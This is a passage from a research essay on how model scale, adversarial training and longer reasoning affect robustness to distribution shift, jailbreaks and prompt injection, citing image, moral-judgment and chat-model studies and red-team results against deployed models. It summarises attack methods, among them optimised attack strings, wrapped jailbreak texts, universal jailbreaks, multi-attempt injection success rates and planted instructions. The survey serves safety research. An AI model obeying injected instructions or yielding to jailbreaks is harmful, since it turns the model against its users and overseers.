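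To fix this, they predicted accuracy on the shifted tests from both ordinary scores, fitting a plane instead of a line. Most of the advantage then disappeared. Across four shifted tests, the average effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For CLIP-style models trained on LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, it fell from 5.96 to 0.00. The plane also fitted much better than the line. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, the line explained 22% of the variation among the models in the LAION comparison, and the plane explained 98%.

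Some larger LAION models that Shi and colleagues downloaded kept an advantage on ImageNet-R, where they were 7.5 points above the plane, but they were slightly below it on two other tests. The method also requires access to the training distribution, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's own CLIP, whose data are private. It works only for shifts where accuracy on the line holds. Accuracy on the line fails for some shifts, and occasionally the models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on the shifted data.

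CLIP's scores on the shifted tests still stand, and a developer who needs a classifier for paintings should still prefer it. But CLIP seems to do well mainly because its training data included more kinds of images, and much less because it generalizes better than other models to kinds it wasn't trained on. This explanation may understate CLIP's robustness. A test set drawn from LAION probably contains drawings and paintings, so correcting for the score on it may remove some of the ability that ImageNet-R is supposed to measure.

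### Sketches in the training data

ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white drawings, is very different from the training data of a model trained almost entirely on photographs, but it may not be so different from that of a model trained on the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION, a web dataset, and found near-copies of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly labelled up to 69% of the sketches with near-copies there, but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart there.

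They then removed the 8.3 million training images that resembled a test sketch more closely than ImageNet's training images did, and retrained CLIP from scratch. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet classifier with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

This left a loophole. A sketch of a cat may teach a model how sketches work in general and so help it with a sketch of a dog, and millions of such drawings were still in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the entire style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, trained classifiers on most of these labels, and kept 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. They also cleaned the test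 sets in the same way. CLIP models trained on different collections of 57 million images then scored as follows:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

On most tests of renditions such as drawings and paintings, a model trained only on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as a model trained on web images that included renditions. This ratio stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million images to 57 million.

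Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data creates only an illusion of generalising to new domains, but "illusion" seems a little strong for their results. A score of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes, and models that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given level, so models do learn something about drawings from photographs. On shifted photographs, the photographs-only model had as much effective robustness as one trained on everything. The experiments also varied only the data and used one fairly small network, so they do not show whether a much larger network would learn more from photographs alone.

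Still, the result matters for invented options. If a model handles drawings mainly because the web is full of them, then larger training sets help by making unfamiliar cases familiar, which works only for cases that somebody has already recorded. An evaluator may judge the rotating towns sensibly by combining what it has learned about lotteries, small towns and local laws, which all appear in existing text. But more text won't include anyone's experience of living in the rotating towns.

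### Distortions that are rare on the web

The web is also full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so the corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose in 2019 no longer test whether a model can handle something new. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six distortions designed to be rare even in LAION. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller photographs, another redraws it as bent vertical lines, and others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes. These shifts are artificial, but they come closer to testing extrapolation than sketches do.

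They ran 58 vision models on the distorted pictures and had 19 people classify a sample in a laboratory, choosing among 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat". A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on tests like this. This time the best models roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and clearly beat them on the other three, although people still did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds, so the comparison may somewhat favor the models.

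This is good evidence that recent large models can handle some kinds of input they have almost certainly never seen. It supports the claim that accuracy under shift rises, but it is much weaker evidence that the gap closes. One large CLIP-based model labelled 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly but averaged only 57% across the six distortions, ranging from 88% with a checkerboard of light and dark squares to 25% with stickers. After training on distorted examples, the same model averaged 88%, so the distorted pictures still held enough information to identify most of the objects, and the original model was failing to use it.

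Li and colleagues also checked whether models and people got the same pictures wrong. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical mistakes, the scores ranged from 0 to about 0.4. Models that were as accurate as people often reached their answers differently. This hardly matters for photographs, where answers can be checked against known labels, but it matters more for values, because the usual evidence that an evaluator is right is that it agrees with people on the cases they have judged.

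### Moral judgments

There is little evidence on values. A good test would present models of many sizes with dilemmas written after their training ended, and compare their judgments with those of people who had thought about the same dilemmas. The closest studies each do part of this.

The test with the widest range of model sizes uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) gave up to 10,000 such scenarios to 75 versions of language models, with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. It estimated how much nine factors, such as age, species and the number of people at risk, affected each model's choices, then measured the distance between these nine estimates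 and the human averages.

A model's distance D from the human averages fell with its size S roughly as D ∝ S^−0.10. A tenfold increase in size cuts the distance by about 21%, and halving it takes about a thousandfold increase. Size explained about half of the variation between models. An earlier study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), found the same tendency in a smaller group of open models, with exceptions within some model families.

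The trend is real but is weak evidence about new situations. The scenarios are new combinations of a few fixed ingredients, in a format that has been public for years, so they are more like new photographs than sketches. Takemoto also favoured models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, so the trend may partly reflect that tuning rather than scale. Because the nine factors include social status and physical fitness, moving closer to the average human answer is not always a moral improvement.

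Rewording is a more direct test of whether a model has learned what people care about. A model should give the same verdict when only the wording changes, and a different one when a small change in wording makes the act morally different. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested the second requirement. Earlier work had found a correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings of 464 published scenarios and those of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words, or in one case a single letter, to alter the meaning substantially. Here are four of the reworded scenarios, with the average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Negative ratings mean the act was judged wrong.

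| Change to the scenario | People, before → after | GPT-4o-mini, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him becomes to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour becomes on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself becomes before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
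| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to gain information becomes taking his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

In the first three, people's answers changed but the model's barely did. In the fourth, the model's answers changed about as much as people's. Agreement with people was weaker on the reworded scenarios, even for a model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. Models also gave different answers from one another on these scenarios.

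Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalise to similar strings of words, not to similar meanings, but 30 scenarios are too few to support such a broad claim. They wrote the changes expecting models to miss them, so the results show that such failures exist, not how common they are among ordinary new dilemmas. They also acknowledge that some related failures, such as confusing a word with its opposite, have become rarer in larger models. GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and a stronger model might well notice the mosquito.

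They cite earlier work by Garcia and colleagues for the first requirement, that harmless rewording should not change a verdict. Garcia and colleagues found that the framing of a scenario shifted models' moral judgments more than people's. None of these studies shows how either kind of failure changes with model size when other factors are held constant.

Language models may reach the same moral verdicts as people for different reasons. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models about a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They compared the models' answers with those of two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742. The models' average ratings of the doctor's character in the four cases correlated with the smaller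 group's at 0.90 to 0.95. However, a high correlation is easy to get with only four averages. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the doctor almost the same for staying silent as for going to the newspaper.

The models differed more from people in their ratings of the doctor's motives. Every model rated a doctor who reported the fraud as having more desire to help others than one who kept quiet, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, but people in the smaller group saw no such difference. People also suspected the doctor of more hostility towards a colleague when the doctor reported the fraud, while the models' ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently. In four of the five models, suspected hostility counted less against the doctor's character than it did for people. Wu and Dreher note that it's impossible to tell from ratings given together in one answer how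 a person or a model reached its verdict.

If the difference is real, it would show up mainly in cases where the right judgment depends on motive. An evaluator that gives too little weight to hostile motives could agree with people about most whistleblowers but still approve of the rotating towns when the officials running the lottery designed it to scatter their opponents.

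## Controlled experiments on model size, training and attack

To measure how scale affects worst-case robustness, researchers attack models of many sizes in the same way and compare the results. Tests on shifted data can't measure this because they don't include a search for the inputs that would make each model fail. Researchers have run these comparisons on image classifiers, text classifiers and chat models. Scale alone has improved robustness only some of the time. It has helped more consistently when combined with training against attacks.

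### Scaling laws for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted such laws to adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. Their attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The networks had between 6 million and 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they used image generators to make training sets of 5 million to 100 million artificial ones. In simplified form, one of their formulas is

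Loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. In the full version, B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial pictures are. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The loss combines errors on ordinary and attacked pictures. Converting it into accuracy under attack gives a ceiling of about 90%, even with perfectly realistic training pictures.

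The laws implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too big for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more data, and accuracy under attack rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their best network, trained with more computation, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 93.68% on ordinary pictures. Schmidt and colleagues had suspected that CIFAR-10 was too small for robust learning, and these results support that suspicion.

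Further progress by this route seems to require far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time, whereas their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. The estimate extends a curve far beyond the runs used to fit it and assumes that the type of network and the training method stay the same, so the exact figure is unreliable. The slow improvement within the measured range is much better established.

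Vision transformers, a different type of network, have already done slightly better. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained two sizes of vision transformer, the larger with about three times as many parameters as the smaller.

| Network and training | Ordinary pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2,000 epochs | 94.35% | 71.31% |
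| Larger, 2,000 epochs | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Smaller, 6,000 epochs | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger, 10,000 epochs | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Tripling either the model size or the training time raised accuracy under attack by about one point. Ordinary accuracy also rose, so scaling up did not worsen the trade-off between the two here.

The current record depends on which attack is used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse, a modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, as the most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 models, with a score of 75.28% under AutoAttack. But RobustBench, the public leaderboard that supplied Bunzel's figures, ranks it below the unmodified network, because an attack adapted to the modification cuts its score to 73.10%. The 74.97% in the table therefore seems to be the highest score that no stronger attack is known to have lowered. *VanillaBench* also compares robust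 models with ordinary versions of the same or similar networks. On average, the robust models were 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, although the ordinary models' scores came from other publications with their own training recipes.

All these networks had adversarial training, so the laws don't describe the effect of scale alone. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) doesn't fill this gap, because it measured average-case robustness by the definitions used here. Its "attacks" on 36 vision models were mostly random noise, masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style, which nobody had optimised against the models. A tenfold increase in model size reduced attack success by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data reduced it by 3.2%.

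### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the predicted ceiling near 90% was a flaw in their formula or a real limit, so three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled the best network. The three people correctly classified about 64% of them on average. If people also recognised all 7,371 attacked pictures that the network had labelled correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

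People failed mainly because the attack had changed what the picture showed. The team classed 727 pictures as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the object named in the label. In 39% of these, the attack had produced something that looked like a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

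The match between the two 90% figures may be partly a coincidence. Only three people took part, all from the team, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. The invalid pictures also make up 7.3% of the test set, slightly less than the missing 10%. Still, the benchmark counts some correct answers as failures, such as when the attack has turned a horse into a cat and the network labels the picture "cat".

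The same problem would be much worse for proposals about how to live. Suppose a search keeps changing the proposal for rotating towns until an evaluator's score goes up. The changes may exploit a flaw in the evaluator, or they may improve the arrangement, for instance by adding a permanent body to look after dams and forests. The score rises in both cases, so we need a judgment from outside the evaluator to tell them apart.

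### Text classifiers without safety training

Language models allow a test over a much wider range of sizes. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested two model families in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Pythia is a set of ten models trained on the same text, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in this experiment. Qwen2.5, from Alibaba, is more capable, and the versions they used had 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They modified each model to choose between two labels by replacing its last layer, then trained it on 20,000 examples of a task.

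Two of the tasks were ordinary ones, deciding whether an email is spam and whether a film review on IMDB is positive. Two artificial tasks involved checking whether two passwords match (PasswordMatch) and whether one word is longer than another (WordLength). The last two, Helpful and Harmless, came from people's preferences between pairs of answers from an AI assistant.

The attacks added a short string of text to the input without changing the right answer. The strongest attack used the model's gradients to improve the string step by step, separately for each input. The attack success rate was the share of correctly classified inputs that the model got wrong after the string was added, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes didn't count as successful attacks.

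Size helped on some tasks and not on others. On IMDB, the strongest attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to give some protection on IMDB and Harmless, but none on Spam. (Howe and colleagues set a different attack strength for each task, so the numbers show how success changes with size within a task, not which task is the most vulnerable.)

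Chance probably explains some of the unevenness. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, found that using a slightly different checkpoint from the end of training, or a different random seed, could matter more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Each Pythia size had been trained from scratch only once. With many training runs per size, the ups and downs on Spam might average out into a weak downward trend. That trend would still be of little help to a developer, who usually trains a large model once and has to accept whatever robustness that run produces.

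Helpful and Harmless are the tasks closest to value judgments, because developers train reward models on comparisons of this kind. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attack somewhat better on Harmless, but size had no obvious benefit on Helpful. The classifiers were also poor at both tasks before any attack. The largest Qwen2.5 model scored 71% on each in its worst training run, where guessing would score 50%. The largest Pythia model scored 60.9% on Helpful, the same as the smallest, despite having about 1,500 times as many parameters.

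People disagree about many such comparisons, so no classifier could score anywhere near 100%. But these classifiers had probably learned only a rough version of what people prefer, and many of their correct answers must have been close calls that a small change to the input could reverse. An evaluator that had learned people's judgments well might be more robust to attack. The experiment doesn't test one, so it is weak evidence either way about a superintelligence's evaluator.

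### What adversarial training adds

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attack. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image experiments.

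Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall. Models that were more robust at the start kept their lead but did not extend it. Scale therefore made each attacked example more useful for training. This would matter most when examples are scarce, for instance when people have to find failures by hand.

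A defence is of limited use if it works only against the attack used in training, so Howe and colleagues also tested the models against a different attack. In this table, "strong" means the gradient-guided attack.

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, string at the end | A weaker search method, string at the end | Models of every size resisted it better |
| Random strings at the end | Strong, string at the end | Small models gained somewhat; larger ones gained little |
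| Strong, string at the end | Strong, string near the end | Larger models kept most of their protection; some small ones stopped improving |
| Strong, string at the end | Strong, string at the start | No model was reliably protected |

The last two rows come from Pythia models on the Spam task. When the string was moved from the end to a nearby position, larger models resisted the attack better than smaller ones. When it was moved to the start of the email, models of every size failed, although a person who had learned to ignore a meaningless string at the end would ignore one at the start too. This suggests the models had learned something fairly specific to the position of the attack. Howe and colleagues ran the start-of-email test with only one random seed, but the failure was similar across sizes.

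The second row is less settled, because the 2024 report found the opposite. In that report, training on random strings helped against the strong attack only in larger models, which it suggested had learned a general rule, such as ignoring odd text at the end. The later paper covers models up to about ten times larger and found that small models benefited more. However, small models began with attack success above 95%, so they had more room to improve. Together, the two reports don't support a firm claim about how size affects this kind of transfer.

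### When both sides spend more

An attacker can also use more computation, and Howe and colleagues found that attack success rises smoothly with the amount used. They measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against Pythia models on Spam, after different amounts of adversarial training. If the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the 2% rate by less than doubling their own. This held for every model size tested, and the defender was at an even greater disadvantage when the attack was new.

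Suppose that using a hundred times more compute for adversarial training forces the attacker to use only ten times more. If both sides increase their compute a hundredfold, an attacker who started with just enough ends up with ten times what they need. Adversarial training still makes attacks harder, but the compute needed for an attack grows more slowly than the compute used for defence.

For a given amount of computation spent on defence, a larger model took more computation to attack. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it. Part of the reason is that each query to a larger model uses more computation. This would also apply to a planner, which has to run its evaluator on each option it scores. But the trend comes from one task and one type of attack, and the defender did not yet have the advantage with any model in the experiment.

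### Scale with safety training

In their one test of chat models, Howe and colleagues added attack strings to requests that each model had refused. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This time, robustness increased with every step up in model size. Howe and colleagues think the reason is safety training, which teaches models to refuse or avoid harmful behaviour and may include examples of attacks. If larger models learn more from each example, the same safety training should protect them better.

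This explanation is plausible, but comparisons of released chat models can't confirm it, because they don't isolate the effect of scale and their results conflict. Developers rarely publish their safety training in full, and they may put more work into their largest models. A steady improvement with size could therefore come from scale, from better safety training, or from larger models learning more from the same training.

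*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 chat models with up to 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions, asked first directly and then with a range of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to help with something it would normally refuse). Model size barely correlated with average attack success (a rank correlation of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match). Larger models tended to do worse against two attacks that place the request inside a long, meaningful text, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50. One of these attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time against a model with 360 million parameters and 61.4% of the time against a version with 1.7 billion.

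Wang and colleagues explain this by comprehension. Very small models often failed to follow an elaborate prompt and answered with something irrelevant, which counts as a failed attack. A larger model understands the prompt well enough to do what the attacker wants. The StableLM family shows how size can help and hurt at once:

| StableLM 2 chat model | Direct request | Long-text attack 1 | Long-text attack 2 | Average of all attacks |
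|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion parameters | 75.7% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| 12 billion parameters | 18.6% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 51.4% |

The larger model was much better at refusing direct requests but worse at resisting both elaborate attacks. Whether scale appeared to make the model family safer therefore depended on which of these was tested.

Training made a large difference between models of the same size. One version of the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM model was trained on example answers, and a second version was then trained further on human preferences. The further training raised the average attack success rate from 41.7% to 60.5%, so training on human preferences does not guarantee robustness. This stage was presumably meant to make people like the model more, and the developers may not have included many refusals in the preference data.

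Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, reports a much stronger benefit from size. The study covers twelve models with up to 671 billion parameters. Each received 400 plain harmful requests and then the same requests wrapped in published jailbreak texts. These were the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | Plain requests | Wrapped requests | Odds of success multiplied by |
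|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 |
| 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 |
| 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 |

The wrapped texts succeeded far less often against the largest model, but that model had also complied with fewer plain requests. To separate the two effects, Pal uses log-odds, the same scale as in the plots of accuracy on shifted data. Wrapping raised the log-odds by 2.90, 2.39 and 2.06 in the three Qwen models, and by 1.7 to 2.9 across all twelve models. The small decline with size may come from errors by the automatic judge that scored the answers. If the judge wrongly counted 1% of safe answers as harmful and missed 10% of harmful ones, the corrected shifts would be 3.27, 2.60 and 2.80, which show no steady trend.

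On this evidence, larger chat models fail less often under attack mainly because they fail less often in general, and an attack still multiplies the odds of failure several times. For example, if wrapping multiplied the odds by 7.9, a developer would have to get the success rate for plain requests below about 0.13% to keep the rate for wrapped requests below 1%. This resembles the relation between error rates and distances under random noise.

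Pal acknowledges the confounds. The smaller models ran locally in a compressed form, while companies hosted the larger ones, possibly with extra filters. The models also used different sampling rules, and the larger ones were often newer or better trained for safety. Size alone didn't determine robustness either. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, complied with 25.4% of wrapped requests, while a Llama model with 3 billion complied with 53.8%, although part of Phi's lead depends on how the judge counted incoherent answers.

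### Why the studies disagree

The conflict comes partly from the range of sizes tested. Wang and colleagues' main sample stops at 5 billion parameters, where better comprehension may help an attacker as much as it helps the model to refuse. Pal's sample includes much larger models, and attack success falls most between 7 billion and about 70 billion parameters. A narrow range can also hide a real trend. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters and concluded that size does not significantly predict robustness. But they found a fairly strong correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. Seven models are too few to distinguish that reliably from chance, so the result is compatible with a substantial benefit from size.

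The strength of the attack also matters. Pal's jailbreak texts were fixed in advance, and developers may have trained recent large models on similar ones. An attacker who adapts the prompt to each model can search for whatever weakness remains. Pal mentions two earlier results that fit this explanation. HarmBench, a standard set of attack tests, showed no effect of size within model families from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. In a group of models derived from DeepSeek's, a gradient-guided attack succeeded about 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion. Fixed texts are closer to an average-case test than adaptive attacks are, so on this reading the chat-model studies show the same contrast between average-case and worst-case robustness, on a smaller scale.

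Attack strength doesn't fully explain the results, though. Howe and colleagues used an adaptive attack on the safety-trained Qwen2.5 models and still found that robustness improved with size. Safety training probably explains this difference. Larger models with good safety training can be more robust than smaller ones in their family even under adaptive attack, but those with weak safety training may only be better at following the attacker's instructions.

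Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Pal tested the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and so did Wang and colleagues. Their success rates for plain requests were similar, at 11.8% and 12.9%. For requests wrapped in human-written jailbreak texts, Pal reports 70.8% and Wang and colleagues report 14.9%. Pal's figure falls only to 39.7% if every incoherent answer counts as a failed attack. The two studies used different questions, texts, judges and sampling rules, any of which could explain the gap.

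The scoring method alone can cause large errors. When Niloy and Rahaman scored the same answers from a Llama model in two ways, a simple search for refusal phrases gave a failure rate of 40.8%, while a language model judge gave 18.4%. The search had missed many refusals because they contained curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. The language model judge has not been checked against people's ratings. Trends within one study are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons of rates between studies.

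A cleaner experiment would give chat models of several sizes identical safety training, then attack each one adaptively with the same budget. Howe and colleagues' experiments with adversarially trained classifiers come closest so far. Scale and adversarial training worked well together, but the protection weakened as the attacks differed more from those used in training. An evaluator has the same problem if a planner's search finds a kind of error that nobody thought to include in the evaluator's training.

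### Longer reasoning at run time

Zaremba and colleagues found that OpenAI's early reasoning models resisted many attacks better when they reasoned for longer. The clearest gains came on tasks with one right answer, such as arithmetic problems with a planted instruction to give a wrong result. Longer reasoning was less reliable when the rules were ambiguous about what counts as harmful, because an attacker could look for wording that seemed to be allowed.

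Longer reasoning gives a model a chance to check its first answer, which greater size alone does not. A classifier that processes its input once has no later step in which to detect that a strange string has changed its answer. A reasoning model can go back to the user's request and discard the planted instruction, but only if its later steps don't repeat the mistake.

Reasoning steps can also be a weakness when the attacker can see them, as in the experiments of Wu, Xiang and colleagues. One likely reason is that each extra step is another chance to reveal something harmful. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, the overall chance would be about 10% for 100 steps and about 63% for 1,000. Hiding the steps prevents an attacker from getting harmful information from them, but it would not help if the system could act on a bad step before it finished reasoning.

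Comparisons of released models add little evidence about reasoning. In Pal's study, wrapped requests succeeded 9.4% and 13.4% of the time against the two Google Gemini models, which reasoned before answering. The rates were similar for DeepSeek-V3 (12.0%) and the largest Qwen2.5 model (12.6%), but the models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of reasoning.

The difference between definite and arguable answers is probably the most important part of these results for a system that evaluates new arrangements. With more time to think, the system might notice that the rotating towns would break up most friendships every ten years. But if it had learned to give friendship too little weight, it could think about this at length and still approve of the towns.

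## Attacks on deployed models and superhuman Go programs

Comparisons of released chat models can't isolate the effect of size. Attacks on commercial products are even harder to interpret, because newer models often run behind newer filters too. But these attacks test real safeguards against determined people who change their approach when it fails.

### The cost of finding a failure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, works with leading companies to attack their models before criminals do. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to comply with a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

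Breaking the systems had come to take more effort, though. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Breaking the older system took an expert ten minutes with a publicly known weakness, while breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. Worst-case robustness, strictly defined, had not improved, because an attacker could still make either system fail. But that definition doesn't include the effort needed to find a failure, and an attacker with only an hour would have broken only the older system.

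AISI continued to find jailbreaks in 2026. The Decoder reported that in six hours AISI developed one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The security company Penligent, citing the GPT-5.6 system card (OpenAI's published report on testing the model), says AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further searching to uncover similar ones.

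FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, got a more encouraging result for the same family of models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under identical conditions, using a toolkit that automatically recombines known attack techniques. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

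The two findings about GPT-5.6 are compatible. OpenAI had fixed the attacks that AISI found, and FAR.AI's headline prices assume a low-effort attacker who doesn't learn from what works. FAR.AI adds that for some models, real expertise yielded ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A model can hold against one attacker and fail against a better one, so a report that it "held" means little unless it describes the attacker. All four models were among the leading ones of mid-2026, so differences in general ability probably don't explain a more than hundredfold gap in prices.

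### One attempt and two hundred

Many of the published figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to take over a model's behaviour by placing instructions where the model will read them. A direct injection comes from the user, while an indirect one is in material the model handles for the user, such as an email or a web page.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports how often attacks succeeded by number of attempts, as summarised by VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one attempt in 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

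The success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the rate for a single attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts about 86% of the time, and almost certainly within 200. The measured rate is lower because the scenarios differ in difficulty. Attacks succeeded almost immediately in some scenarios, but every attempt failed in about a fifth of them.

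An earlier model shows the same pattern at three points. Gray Swan, a security company that runs attack competitions, tested Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results:

| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Judging by the first row alone, this model fails about one time in twenty, but an attacker with a hundred attempts would break it more often than not. Which row matters depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and the consequences of each failed attempt for them. A planner that compares a million arrangements is like an attacker with many attempts, although it isn't trying to break anything.

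Developers have not always published how attack success changes with repeated attempts. In the spring of 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic showed how success rose with repeated attempts, OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra does give rates for several attempts.

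Newer models resist attacks much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in Gray Swan's tests, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, it fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

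But the attacks on Astra came from a fixed collection that Gray Swan gathered in earlier competitions. Like Pal's fixed jailbreak texts, they test something closer to average-case robustness than attacks adapted to Astra would.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 injection attempts had all failed. If those attempts had been independent and of one kind, the success rate for that kind would very probably be below 0.05%. This bound applies only to the average attempt by the people who took part, not to the best attempt anyone could make. Willison took the result as a sign that injection had become much harder, but still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

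### Competitions and the effect of capability

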